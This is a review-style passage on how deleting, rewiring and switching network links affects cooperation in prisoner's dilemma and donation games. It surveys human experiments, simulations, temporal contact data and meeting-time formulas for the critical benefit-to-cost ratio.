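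If one player can form a link without the other's consent, cooperators can only partly escape defectors, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose cooperators always cut links to defectors, and defectors always link to cooperators. When a mixed pair is selected for rewiring, each player is equally likely to decide, so the pair ends up linked half the time. At any rewiring rate above zero, the share of mixed pairs that are linked therefore approaches 50 per cent, and a higher rate gets it there sooner. Starting from 20 per cent, the share would reach 50 per cent after one round at a rate of 100 per cent, but only about 40 per cent after ten rounds at a rate of 10 per cent. If new links required consent, as in the experiment of Wang and colleagues, the share would fall towards zero, and faster rewiring would be better. Real players were less consistent than this, and the calculation cannot explain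 why a rate of 70 per cent worked better than 30 per cent.

Shirado and colleagues also expect that their results would have differed if both players had to agree to a link. They consider the rise and fall of cooperation more important than the exact position of the peak, which is sensible given that they tested only ten groups at each rate.

At a rate of 30 per cent, cooperation was stable in Rand and colleagues' experiment but declined in Shirado and colleagues', although the payoffs, the initial density of links and the linking rule were the same. The length of the games may explain the difference. Shirado and colleagues ran every game for 15 rounds, while Rand and colleagues' games continued with probability 0.8 after each round. That gives an expected length of five rounds, which may be too short for a slow decline to show.

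#### Agreement with the models

The peak contradicts the prediction of Santos and colleagues that the faster players react to bad partners, the more easily cooperators win. It looks more like the result of Fu and colleagues' model, in which an intermediate rate is best. However, very fast switching in that model separates cooperators from defectors too early, whereas cooperators in the experiment defected because they could not separate themselves from defectors.

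Players in the model of Santos and colleagues also form links without the new partner's consent, so consent alone cannot explain why their result differs from the experiment. However, their model keeps the number of links constant, whereas people in the experiment kept adding links until 60 to 70 per cent of all possible links existed, or about ten per player in a group of 17. A cooperator then gave up about 500 points per round, compared with about 160 at the start. Wang and colleagues found that cooperation kept rising with the speed of change, which is closer to the result of Santos and colleagues, even though the number of links also grew in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

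### Why people cooperate when others can drop them

Unlike simulated players who only copy others, people can cooperate in advance to avoid losing partners. Two observations by Wang and colleagues suggest that they do. Cooperation was higher in changeable networks than in fixed ones from the start, before anyone had dropped a partner. It collapsed near the end of the game, when players had little left to lose by being dropped.

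Actually being dropped may also change behaviour. The Harvard Crimson (2011) reported that in Rand and colleagues' experiment, players who had refused to give were twice as eager to cooperate after others had excluded them. But Shirado and colleagues found that some defectors kept defecting no matter how many links they lost.

The threat was not strong enough to explain cooperation by itself, at least under the rules of Rand and colleagues. In the 30 per cent condition, a given partner had a 15 per cent chance per round of being able to cut the link. Suppose that a partner always cooperates and cuts a link to a defector at the first opportunity. A defector earns 100 points per round from this partner as long as the game and the link both last, so it can expect

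100 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.85) = 312.5 points,

while a player who cooperates keeps the link and can expect 50/(1 − 0.8) = 250. Defecting would pay until the rewiring rate reached 50 per cent. People must therefore have had other reasons to cooperate, such as the prospect of attracting new partners, the fear that partners would defect in return, or a plain preference for cooperating.

Jordan and colleagues looked for the first of these motives. They reasoned that people on a fixed network should mostly respond in kind to their current neighbours, but that when links change often, people might cooperate even when surrounded by defectors, because cooperating can attract better neighbours. The researchers conclude that cooperation was not contagious in the networks that changed more often, because defectors were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did.

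Their data support this only in part. Across all rounds, defectors with more cooperating neighbours were significantly more likely to start cooperating in every condition, and the estimated effect was larger in the 30 per cent condition than in the fixed network. The motive can therefore explain behaviour in at most part of the game. Jordan and colleagues had predicted it would matter mainly in the early rounds, because by round 5 players were forming only about as many links as they cut.

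People's motives for cooperating also seem to differ. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* (Melamed, Simpson and Harrell, 2017) classified people as egoistic or prosocial before they played in networks made up of one type or an even mix of both. Being able to change links raised cooperation among prosocial people but not clearly among egoists. If people cooperated only to keep profitable partners, egoists should have cooperated more too.

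#### Responding in kind

People also respond to their neighbours' moves directly, and Shirado and colleagues measured how strongly. If m is the share of a player's neighbours who cooperated in the last round, then on average

a cooperator switches to defection with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2.06 + 4.94m)), and

a defector switches to cooperation with probability 1/(1 + exp(2.15 − 2.5m)).

Suppose 65 per cent of players cooperate and everyone's neighbours are a fair sample of the population. About 24 per cent of cooperators then stop cooperating and 37 per cent of defectors start. In a population of 100, about 16 players stop cooperating and 13 start, so cooperation declines. If links to defectors disappear until 80 per cent of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, only 13 per cent of cooperators stop. Cutting links thus helps cooperation by preventing cooperators from retaliating. This effect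 is absent from models in which players only copy higher earners.

### Other ways to respond to a defector

In the experiments of Rand and colleagues and Shirado and colleagues, a player who withheld cooperation to punish one defector also hurt every other neighbour. Players could target a defector only by dropping them, so dropping partners may look more important in these experiments than it would be elsewhere.

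In *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, Melamed and colleagues tested this in a much larger experiment. They placed 2,675 participants in fixed or changeable networks that were initially either random or clustered, and varied how much information players had about others' past behaviour. Cooperation was high in changeable networks, but according to a summary from Northwestern University, it was just as high in fixed networks when players could choose a separate move for each partner. So people may not need to delete links if they can refuse to cooperate with particular partners. The results of Fehl and colleagues suggest otherwise, because their players could already choose separate moves and still cooperated more when they could also leave.

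The initial structure mattered only when links were fixed. Clustering predicted cooperation in fixed networks, but not when people could change their links and cooperators could form clusters themselves.

Two experiments found that reputation guides the choice of partners, but they disagree about whether it also raises cooperation. In the experiment of Melamed and colleagues, information about past behaviour affected whom people chose as partners but not how much they cooperated. Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, in *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*, argue that reputation is what promotes cooperation in changeable networks. They found that a longer record of past actions made links last longer and led cooperators to group together more. *Know Thy Neighbor*, another experiment on changeable networks, found that charging for information about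 past behaviour can reduce cooperation.

Moving away seems to promote cooperation less than cutting particular links does. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move on a grid with empty sites and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as those at the edges stopped tolerating defectors. Unlike cutting a link, moving on a grid makes a player leave good neighbours along with bad ones.

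### Recent experiments

The preference for links between cooperators also appears in newer data. Ando, Nishi and Handcock (2025), in *Statistical Modeling of Networked Evolutionary Public Goods Games*, analysed an experiment from November 2024 with 120 people in 20 groups of six. The payoffs were the same as those of Rand and colleagues, but either player could cut a link and both had to agree to form one. After each of seven rounds, five pairs could form or cut a link. Players saw their neighbours' wealth and last moves, and the links among those neighbours.

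The researchers estimated that, between equally wealthy players who share no neighbours, a link has an 84 per cent chance of surviving a round if it joins a cooperator and a defector, and a 97 per cent chance if it joins two cooperators. Links between players of unequal wealth were less likely to form and to last. The experiment shows how people choose partners, but it had no fixed or reshuffled network for comparison, so it does not show whether that choice raised cooperation.

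Zhu (2026), in *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, re-analysed data on 1,462 players from a 2015 experiment in which 30 per cent of pairs were given a chance to change their link after each round. Defectors who took longer to decide were more likely to cooperate in the next round, and cooperators who took longer were more likely to defect. Quick defectors were also the most willing to form new links. Players may therefore do better to keep hesitant defectors as partners and drop quick ones.

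Zhu also describes two attempts to steer people's choices. Shirado and Christakis found that extra opportunities to cut links raised cooperation, but encouraging random links between cooperators and defectors lowered it. Such links typically harmed the cooperator more than they improved the defector. McKee and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning system to recommend links, and it raised cooperation. The system tended to connect cooperators with defectors in early rounds and separate them later, which suggests that cutting links to defectors immediately is not always best.

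### Removing players

None of these experiments removes players for defecting or earning too little, so none tests the simulations' culls and survival thresholds. Shirado and colleagues removed 152 of their 1,529 participants, but only for being inactive. In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, newcomers joined a network whose links people could break, but the partners were computer programs that participants believed to be people.

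In other experiments, groups vote to expel a member, but these are not played on networks. Shirado and colleagues describe cutting links as a decentralised form of ostracism, since each player decides alone. A defector whose neighbours all cut their links earns nothing, much like a deleted player, but stays in the game and can earn again by finding a new partner.

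## Deleting links without regard to strategy or payoff

Links can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the game, such as when people move away, change jobs or lose touch. Two simulation studies of such changes reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *Emergence of multilevel selection in the prisoner's dilemma game on coevolving random networks*, Szolnoki and Perc (2009) deleted and added links by rules that ignore whether a player cooperates, and cooperators could take over completely. In *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games*, Antonioni and Tomassini (2011) changed links at random, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma almost vanished.

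### Cutting old links after a change of strategy

Szolnoki and Perc simulated 10,000 players on a random network with an average degree of 4. About half of them cooperated at the start. They played the weak prisoner's dilemma with accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation, while three rules changed the network:

1. A player who adopts a new strategy loses all its links except the one to the player it copied.
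2. After every τ rounds, each player gets a new link to a random player.
3. A player who reaches 500 links dies. A newcomer with the same strategy takes its place and keeps one of its links.

Cutting old links represents people leaving their friends behind when they change their beliefs or way of life. If this leaves a former neighbour with no links, the neighbour gets a random new one. The limit of 500 links represents ageing and had little influence in this game.

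Szolnoki and Perc ran 1,000 simulations per setting and recorded how often cooperators won. Every simulation ended with only cooperators or only defectors. Cooperators won every time at temptations to defect up to a certain threshold, which was higher when new links appeared less often.

| Rounds between new links (τ) | Cooperators always won up to |
|---|---|
| 1 | T = 1.1 |
| 10 | T = 1.6 |
| 70 | T = 2.2 |

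The result at τ = 70 covers the whole usual range of T, which ends at 2 because above that value two players would earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

Hubs do not seem to explain this. At τ = 70, cooperators won at T = 1.6 and defectors won at T = 2.7, but in both cases the degree distribution was close to that of the original random network.

#### Why cooperating groups win

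When new links were rare, cooperation rose in steps. At T = 1.5 and τ = 500, short bursts of copying alternated with long pauses in which nobody changed strategy.

The pauses occur because deletion separates the two strategies. A cooperator who copies a defector keeps only its link to that defector, so it no longer has any cooperating neighbours. A defector who copies a cooperator likewise loses its defecting neighbours. After many such changes, the network consists of nearly isolated groups in which everyone plays the same strategy. Players in such a group have no other strategy to copy, so they stop losing links. The pause lasts about τ rounds, until new links join the groups.

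During a pause, cooperators earn payoffs from each other while defectors earn nothing, however many links they have. When the groups reconnect, each player makes one new link and receives one on average. If half the population cooperates, roughly one of these two links leads to a cooperator, so at T = 1.6 an average defector earns about 1.6. A connected group of ten cooperators has at least nine links, so its members earn an average of at least 1.8 from their old partners. With about 1 more from a new partner, they earn at least 2.8 or so in total. Defectors therefore copy cooperators more often than the reverse.

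Deletion also limits the damage when a cooperator copies a defector. If the cooperator is at the edge of a group, it loses its links to the rest of the group when it switches, so defection cannot spread through it to its former partners. The defector it copied also stops earning anything from the new defector. When a defector copies a cooperator, the cooperator gains a cooperating partner.

At τ = 1, new links arrive before the groups can separate, and the population behaves much like a well-mixed one. The highest temptation at which cooperation survived peaked at about τ = 70, then fell slightly and levelled off as new links became rarer. Szolnoki and Perc explain that the decline occurs because isolation is never complete, so longer pauses give defectors more time to take over groups they are still in contact with.

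The rules treat cooperators and defectors alike, but they do not delete links at random. The link that remains always joins two players with the same strategy, so deletion sorts players by strategy. A control that deleted the same number of links from randomly chosen players would show how much this sorting matters, but the study did not include one.

#### The same rules in other games

In a companion paper, *Resolving social dilemmas on evolving random networks*, Szolnoki and Perc (2009) applied the same rules to a wider range of payoffs, adding new links either every round or every 500 rounds.

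| Game | New links every round | New links every 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperators survive up to T = 1.1 if S = 0, and never if S is below −0.037 | only cooperators remain for every T up to 2 if S = 0 |
| Snowdrift | cooperators always survive, often alongside defectors | only cooperators remain wherever T + S = 2 |
| Stag hunt | about as much cooperation as on a fixed random network | defectors win only if T is high and S is below −0.6 |

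The limit of S = −0.037 is very strict. In the donation game, it means that defectors win whenever b/c is below 28.

For some parameter values of the snowdrift game, cooperation rose and fell in cycles when new links were added every round. Cooperators formed clusters around well-connected players. When these players reached 500 links, they were replaced by newcomers with a single link. The clusters then broke up, and defectors spread until new links produced other well-connected players. The cycles disappeared when links were added only every 500 rounds.

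The two papers differ slightly on the role of hubs. The companion paper attributes the success of cooperation at τ = 500 partly to highly connected players who emerge within the groups, whereas the main paper treats unequal degrees as irrelevant. The alternating pauses and bursts are good evidence that groups become isolated, but they do not show that well-connected players contribute nothing.

### Changing links at random on scale-free networks

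Antonioni and Tomassini started with Barabási–Albert networks, which strongly favour cooperation when they stay fixed. The networks had 2,000 players with an average degree of about 8, and half of the players cooperated at first. The researchers tried three kinds of random change:

- **Replacement.** A newly built Barabási–Albert network replaces the old one. Players keep their strategies but get new neighbours, and a former hub may end up with only four links.
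- **Swaps.** Two random links exchange ends, so that links A–B and C–D become, for example, A–D and C–B. Every player keeps its number of links.
- **Rewiring.** A player chosen with probability proportional to its degree loses a random link. The neighbour at the other end replaces the link by preferential attachment.

They made these changes at two rates. Under replacement, a new network appeared every ten rounds or every round. Under swaps and rewiring, players updated their strategies one at a time, and the network changed once after every ten updates or after every update. At the slower rate, swaps affect about 400 of the 8,000 links (5 per cent) in the time each player takes to update once on average.

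The table gives the average share of cooperators over the whole prisoner's dilemma region, with T from 1 to 2 and S from −1 to 0. The shares are low even on fixed networks because the region includes many payoffs at which cooperators die out.

| Change | How players copy | Fixed network | Slower change | Faster change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | proportional imitation | 0.131 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
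| Replacement | highest earner among self and neighbours | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| Replacement | Fermi rule, β = 0.1 | 0.066 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Swaps | proportional imitation | 0.131 | 0.055 | 0.017 |
| Rewiring | proportional imitation | 0.072 | 0.057 | 0.009 |

Cooperation fell in every case. It fell least when players copied the highest earner, but cooperation was already low under that rule. Replacement also reduced cooperation in the other games under proportional imitation, from 0.615 to 0.364 in the stag hunt and from 0.823 to 0.572 in the snowdrift game at the faster rate.

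The rewiring results help to separate two causes of the loss of cooperation. When Antonioni and Tomassini rewired the network before the game and then kept it fixed, the share of cooperators was 0.072, compared with 0.131 on the original network. This part of the loss comes from the new structure, in which hubs are less dominant. The further fall to 0.009 comes from links continuing to change during the game.

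Antonioni and Tomassini argue that constantly changing links make the population behave as if it were well mixed, so hubs no longer promote cooperation as they usually do. Strangers, many of whom defect, replace the neighbours who copied a cooperating hub, while a defecting hub keeps receiving new cooperators to exploit and can maintain a high payoff.

### Isolation or mixing

The two studies differ most in how soon new links follow deletions. In Szolnoki and Perc's model, players who have just changed strategy lose their links to players with the other strategy, and new contacts may not appear for many rounds. In Antonioni and Tomassini's model, a new link replaces each deleted one immediately, so cooperators and defectors keep meeting.

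The two models' results are much closer when links change quickly in both. With new links every round, Szolnoki and Perc's cooperators also lost out to defectors in the prisoner's dilemma as soon as S was slightly negative. Their most impressive results are for S = 0, whereas Antonioni and Tomassini's averages include values of S down to −1. The choice of payoffs therefore explains part of the apparent conflict.

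### Contacts recorded from real life

People's contacts change in patterns that neither model reproduces. *Evolutionary dynamics of time-resolved social interactions* (Cardillo, Petri and colleagues, 2014) simulated games on records of who was physically near whom. Bluetooth devices had logged contacts among 100 students and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) every five minutes for about six months, and among 78 people at a conference every two minutes for four days.

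The simulation treated each person as a player who, in each successive record, played with everyone nearby. Players added up their payoffs over an interval, then copied each other's strategies using the Fermi rule and reset their payoffs to zero. The interval ranged from minutes or hours to the entire recording.

Short intervals favoured defectors. Cooperation increased with the length of the interval until it matched the level on a fixed network that combined all contacts, which happened at about two months for the MIT data.

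The researchers then shuffled the records, which kept the number of times each pair met but broke up long meetings. Cooperation rose, and at an interval of one week, the MIT simulations now came close to the fixed network's level.

Cardillo and colleagues attribute the difference to small, lasting groups. In a short interval, people meet the same few others and have no connection to anyone else, which lets defectors spread within each group. Shuffling the records brings more people into contact during each interval.

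Isolation can undermine cooperation even when cooperating gives a player a higher payoff whatever its partner does, as with T = 0.9, R = 1, S = 0.2 and P = 0. If a cooperator and a defector meet only each other for two records, the cooperator earns 0.4 and the defector 1.8. At β = 1, the value used in the study, the cooperator then copies the defector with probability 0.80, while the defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.20.

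Isolation protects cooperators in Szolnoki and Perc's model because the groups contain only one strategy by the time they become isolated. In the contact data, the isolated groups contain both strategies, so cooperators remain with the defectors who exploit them.

Longer intervals also make selection stronger in this model, because payoffs add up over more records while β stays the same. Cardillo and colleagues found similar results for a broad range of β. The comparison with shuffled records avoids this problem because it uses equal intervals.

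### Updating strategies before contacts change

In *Evolution of Cooperation on Temporal Networks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2016) reached a more favourable conclusion from other contact data. They used recordings from a conference with 113 people, an office with 92, and a high school with 180 students in one year and 327 in another. They divided each recording into snapshots, mostly between 1 and 24 hours long, and linked each pair of people who had met during a snapshot. Players spent g rounds of the weak prisoner's dilemma on one snapshot before moving to the next, and copied strategies by proportional imitation after each round.

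Changing networks produced more cooperation than a fixed network of all contacts at almost every level of temptation to defect and over a broad range of g. They did not when g was small, because contacts changed before clusters of cooperators could form. In the journal version of *Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) use this exception to explain why their results conflict with the 2014 study, in which players updated at most once per snapshot.

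Cooperation did worst in both studies when strategies and contacts changed at similar rates, although rare strategy updates helped cooperators in one study and frequent updates helped them in the other. Players who update much more slowly than contacts change collect payoffs from all their contacts, so they in effect play on a fixed network. If players update much faster, cooperators have time to form clusters within each snapshot of the network.

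Sparseness may explain part of the benefit that Li and colleagues found. Each snapshot contains only some of the links in the fixed network it is compared with, and sparser networks often favour cooperation even when they don't change. In Li and colleagues' simulations on artificial networks, the advantage shrank when each snapshot included more of the links, which fits this explanation. Comparing each changing network with a fixed one of the same density would separate the effect of sparseness from the effect of change.

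#### How much should change at once?

Li and colleagues also measured how much the network changes between consecutive snapshots, by dividing the number of links that appear or disappear by the number present in either snapshot. If two snapshots have ten links each and share six, eight of the fourteen links change, which gives 0.57. A fixed network scores 0, and a network that replaces all its links scores 1.

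Cooperation was highest at intermediate values of the measure of change. Shuffling the times and partners of contacts lowered the measure and raised cooperation, which suggests that the original contacts changed too much. Snapshots of 24 hours, which changed slowly but were also dense, did not produce the most cooperation. These comparisons alone do not establish a best rate of change, because shuffling alters more than the amount of change and longer snapshots also alter density.

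Shuffling also removes bursts, which are short periods when a person has many contacts, followed by long gaps. Li and colleagues conclude that bursts hinder cooperation because people who are active at different times cannot easily form stable clusters.

### Switching between dense and sparse communities

Network changes that ignore players' strategies can also allow cooperation to succeed where it would otherwise fail. In *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks*, Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023) proved a general condition for cooperation to be favoured in the donation game under weak selection and death-birth updating, with accumulated payoffs. The condition covers almost any random pattern of switching among a finite set of networks. They count cooperation as favoured if a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population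 of cooperators.

Their main example has two communities of equal size, joined by a single link. In one community, everyone is linked to everyone else. The other is a star, in which a central player is linked to all the others, who have no links among themselves. When the network switches, the two communities swap structures.

Selection does not favour cooperation on either network alone with 17 or more players, however large the benefit. If the networks switch after each player has updated once on average, (b/c)* is about 7 in large populations. With four stars and four dense communities containing a total of 1,200 players, switching lowers (b/c)* from 188.1 to 3.49.

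This happens because cooperation spreads faster than it declines. In a star, most players have only the central player to copy, so if that player cooperates, cooperation spreads through the community quickly. In the dense community, a cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to benefit everybody, defectors included, so cooperation declines, but more slowly. On a fixed network, cooperators may fill the star but cannot spread into the dense community. After a switch, the cooperators who filled the star decline slowly, while those in the other community can now spread fast, so cooperators gain more than they lose.

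Sparseness cannot explain the improvement here. The two networks have the same number of links when the communities are equal in size, so switching changes which players have many links but not the average degree.

However, if the network goes more than about 2.4N updates per player without switching, where N is the number of players, cooperation fails as it does on a fixed network. Switching between networks that differ less can also help cooperation, but not as much.

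Su and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on communities. When they switched between two random networks or two scale-free networks without communities, cooperation needed a higher b/c than on either kind of fixed network. This agrees with Antonioni and Tomassini's result, although the studies use different copying rules and strengths of selection.

#### Changes in density and speed

To study networks without communities, Su and colleagues divided the links of one network between two networks and switched between them. An equal division was best for cooperation. A very unequal division roughly doubled (b/c)*, because defectors could invade clusters that had formed in the sparse network whenever the dense network returned.

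They also compared regular switching with a mixture of fast and slow periods, keeping the time spent on each network equal. The mixture typically lowered (b/c)* by up to 20 per cent. Fast periods harmed clusters, but clusters could grow during the slow ones.

This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that bursts are harmful, because in their data each person's contacts come in bursts at different times, whereas Su and colleagues alternate periods of rapid change and stability for the whole population. Long stable periods help only if cooperators and their partners are active during them.

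### Links that switch on and off

In the models of Su and colleagues, the whole network changes at once. In *Bursty Switching Dynamics Promotes the Collapse of Network Topologies*, Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025) let each link switch separately between active and dormant. The dormant times followed an exponential distribution, and the active times followed a power law, so a few active times were very long. Players could play and copy only through active links, and a player with none kept its strategy.

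The researchers tested cooperation on random regular networks of 100 players with 4, 6 or 8 links each, using the donation game, death-birth updating and weak selection. On fixed networks of this kind,

(b/c)* = (N − 2) / (N/k − 2),

which gives about 4.3, 6.7 and 9.3. Switching lowered the threshold in all three cases. The improvement was largest when players had many links and the links were least active.

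Fewer active links probably account for much of this. With the longest dormant times in the study, the distributions imply that a link is active about 57 per cent of the time, so a player with eight links has 4.6 active ones on average. Zeng and colleagues note that the average degree cannot predict the new threshold precisely, but they did not compare their model with a fixed network with equally few links.

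The experiment shows that intermittent links can help cooperation, but it does not isolate the effect of the bursts that the title emphasises. Isolating it would require comparing bursty and regular switching with the same average active and dormant times.

#### Hubs on intermittent networks

Intermittent links can also change which networks are best for cooperation. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, repeatedly activated a randomly chosen share of the links in a network of 200 players with an average degree of 6. Under weak selection, cooperation needed a higher b/c on fixed scale-free networks than on fixed regular ones. Scale-free networks did better when only 30 per cent of links were active at a time, but regular networks did better at 70 per cent.

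Hubs help cooperators on the sparse networks because strategies spread through hubs quickly. Cooperators can spread further before the links change, even though their chance of taking over any one fixed scale-free network is lower. This advantage shrank when players had more time between changes, because cooperators on regular networks could then catch up.

Similarity between successive networks also mattered. Cooperators were less likely to take over when the network alternated between scale-free and regular than when all the links came from one underlying network. Even when every change is random, some clusters can survive if later networks reuse many of the same links.

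### The order in which links appear

The order of contacts alone can also affect cooperation. Meng, McAvoy and Li (2025), in *Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions*, rearranged the snapshots in recordings of contacts in an office, a school, an exhibition and a hospital. The value of (b/c)* varied substantially with the order of the snapshots, although the combined set of contacts stayed the same.

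In this model, players earn the average payoff from their current contacts only, but can copy anyone they meet at any time in the recording. Under these rules, cooperation did best when players with few contacts interacted early and hubs interacted later.

A benefit supports cooperation more if it reaches someone likely to share the giver's strategy. A player with few contacts has few people to copy, so it is more likely to have copied the partner who helps it. Early contacts matter most because strategies spread quickly at first. On networks grown by preferential attachment, the natural order, which starts with the future hubs, gave the highest (b/c)*, and the reverse order gave the lowest.

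In this result, players' game partners change but the players they can copy stay the same. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026) examines changes in whom players can copy. On three recorded networks, these changes lowered (b/c)* compared with keeping the network for copying fixed. In earlier models, where the links for playing and copying both changed, frequent switching could suppress cooperation. The effect of deleting a link can therefore depend on whether two players stop playing together, stop copying each other, or both.

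## Calculating which link to remove

In most of the models so far, researchers choose links or players by some rule, delete them and run the game to see the effect. For the donation game under weak selection and death-birth updating, they can instead calculate how removing a particular link before the game would change the critical benefit-to-cost ratio, (b/c)*.

The calculation uses a formula that Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, proved for any connected network on which players average their payoffs:

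(b/c)* = τ₂ / (τ₃ − τ₁).

Here each τ is an average meeting time of two random walkers, which move from node to node along the links.

### Meeting times

τ₂ is the average number of time steps two walkers take to meet on the same node when they start at opposite ends of a two-step random walk. The first node of this walk is chosen with probability proportional to its degree. At every time step, one of the two walkers, chosen at random, moves to a random neighbour. The meeting time is zero if the two-step walk returns to its start. τ₁ and τ₃ are the same averages for walks of one and three steps.

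The walkers trace strategies back in time. Under death-birth updating, every newcomer takes its strategy from a neighbour, who took it from another neighbour, and so on. When selection is weak, payoffs hardly affect this chain, so it is almost a random walk. Two walkers meet where two players' strategies have a common ancestor. The sooner they meet, the more time the two players spend using the same strategy.

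The formula involves walks of one, two and three steps because a cooperator competes for an empty site with that site's other neighbours, who are two steps from the cooperator.

- **Cost.** A cooperator always pays c, while its competitor pays only when it cooperates too. τ₂ measures how long the two have different strategies, so the cooperator's disadvantage is cτ₂.
- **Benefit.** The cooperator's own neighbours are one step away from it, and its competitor's neighbours are three steps away. τ₃ − τ₁ measures how much longer the cooperator's neighbours share its strategy than the competitor's neighbours do, so its advantage is b(τ₃ − τ₁).

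Selection favours cooperation if b(τ₃ − τ₁) exceeds cτ₂, which gives the formula. Finding the meeting times requires solving a system of linear equations, one for each pair of players, or 4,950 equations for 100 players. Each equation sets a pair's meeting time to 1 plus the average meeting time after the next move.

### Regular networks

When each of N players has k neighbours, the solution is τ₁ = N − 1, τ₂ = N − 2 and τ₃ = N + N/k − 3. Substituting these values gives the familiar threshold for regular networks, (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

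| Neighbours per player (k) | τ₁ | τ₂ | τ₃ | (b/c)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99 | 98 | 122 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 99 | 98 | 117 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 99 | 98 | 113.7 | 6.7 |
| 25 | 99 | 98 | 101 | 49 |
| 50 | 99 | 98 | 99 | none |

Fewer links raise τ₃ but leave τ₁ and τ₂ unchanged, so a competitor's neighbours share the cooperator's strategy for less of the time. In very large networks the threshold approaches k, which gives the rule b/c > k of Ohtsuki and colleagues. Chen (2013) had already proved that rule in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*.

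Once players have links to half the population, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. With even more links, the formula gives a negative threshold, so selection can favour spite, in which players lower their own payoff to harm others. *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Block Models* (2018) reports that random networks reach the same limit when each pair of players has a 50 per cent chance of being linked. Removing links from a very dense network can therefore make cooperation possible.

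### When a few links decide the outcome

A ring of four players, A, B, C and D, shows how much one link can matter. Each player has two neighbours, which is half the population, so selection never favours cooperation. If B dies, A and C compete for its site. Both have B and D as neighbours, so they receive the same benefits, but a cooperator also bears the cost of cooperating.

Removing the link between A and D turns the ring into a chain, A–B–C–D. D can now copy only C, so if C cooperates, D probably does too, and C receives a benefit from D that A does not. Solving the equations for the chain gives τ₁ = 53/21, τ₂ = 32/21 and τ₃ = 61/21, so (b/c)* = 32/8 = 4. Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold for all six connected networks of four players, and only the chain had a positive value.

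Removing links can also make cooperation impossible. In a star, the outer players' only neighbour is the central player, so they too receive identical benefits, and selection never favours cooperation. Allen and colleagues found that linking the outer players of a large star in pairs lowers the threshold from infinity to 8. Removing those links would reduce the average degree from 3 to 2, but no benefit would then be large enough for selection to favour cooperation.

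Average degree therefore only partly predicts the threshold. Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. It was positive in 71 per cent of them, and in those it was always above the average degree. Cooperation became harder and eventually impossible as the average degree rose, but networks with the same average degree had very different thresholds. Two networks of six players can have different thresholds even when their nodes have exactly the same degrees.

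According to Allen and colleagues, strong ties between pairs help cooperation most. They measure the strength of a player's ties by the probability that, if the player picks a neighbour at random and that neighbour does the same, the neighbour picks the player back. On a regular network, where every player has k neighbours, this probability is 1/k. On many large networks, the threshold is about 1 divided by a weighted average of this probability over all players.

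### A shortcut for single links

Trying each link and recalculating the threshold would find the best one to remove. With standard methods, the computing time for an exact solution grows as N⁶, where N is the number of players. Testing every link of a sparse network raises this to N⁷, so doubling the number of players multiplies the time by 128.

Meng and Masuda developed a faster approximation. They treat removing a link as gradually reducing its weight from 1 to 0. The weight determines how much the two players interact and how often they copy each other. They calculate the slope of (b/c)* with respect to the weight at 1, then extrapolate to 0. If the slope is 2, lowering the weight by 0.1 should lower the threshold by about 0.2, and removing the link should lower it by 2. The calculation takes about N³ steps per link, so doubling the size of a sparse network multiplies the time for all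 links by 16.

These figures overstate the saving. The N³ steps start from the inverse of an N² × N² matrix, which takes a long time to compute and has 100 million entries for 100 players. Allen and colleagues also describe a fast approximate way to solve the equations, which took 12 seconds on a 2011 laptop for a network of 1,000 players with an average degree of 4. At that speed, testing all 2,000 links one by one would take less than seven hours, and Meng and Masuda's largest networks had only 300 players.

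#### Removal usually helps

Meng and Masuda compared the slope with the exact change on nine networks. Four were artificial, each with 100 players and an average degree of about 6. The other five were based on recorded contacts within a karate club of 34 members and within groups of 42 to 62 weaver birds, sparrows, lizards and dolphins.

Meng and Masuda discuss three of the networks in detail. In the Barabási–Albert network, removing any one of the 291 links lowered the threshold. In an artificial network with two communities, one of the 306 removals raised it, and in the dolphin network, two of the 150 removals raised it. The dolphin network has 159 links, and they presumably left out nine whose removal would have split it.

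They found nothing unusual about the three exceptional links. The links joined players with 2 and 9, 2 and 5, and 2 and 7 neighbours, and each pair was in the same community. But each link has a player with only two neighbours at one end, so removing it leaves that player with one. Such players are rare in the Barabási–Albert network, where newcomers arrive with three links, and no exceptions occurred there. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but this would be easy to test on the remaining networks.

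#### Good rankings, poor estimates

The table shows the correlation between the slope and the exact change in the threshold when Meng and Masuda removed a link, added one, or doubled the weight of an existing one. A perfect prediction would give +1 for adding a link or doubling a weight, and −1 for removing a link, because a positive slope means that weakening the link lowers the threshold.

| Network | Removing a link | Adding a link | Doubling a link's weight |
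|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.87 | −0.55 | 0.99 |
| Barabási–Albert | −0.86 | −0.36 | 0.99 |
| Two communities | −0.80 | −0.39 | 0.98 |
| Communities and unequal degrees | −0.84 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Karate club | −0.88 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Weaver birds | −0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sparrows | −0.95 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| Lizards | −0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Dolphins | −0.72 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

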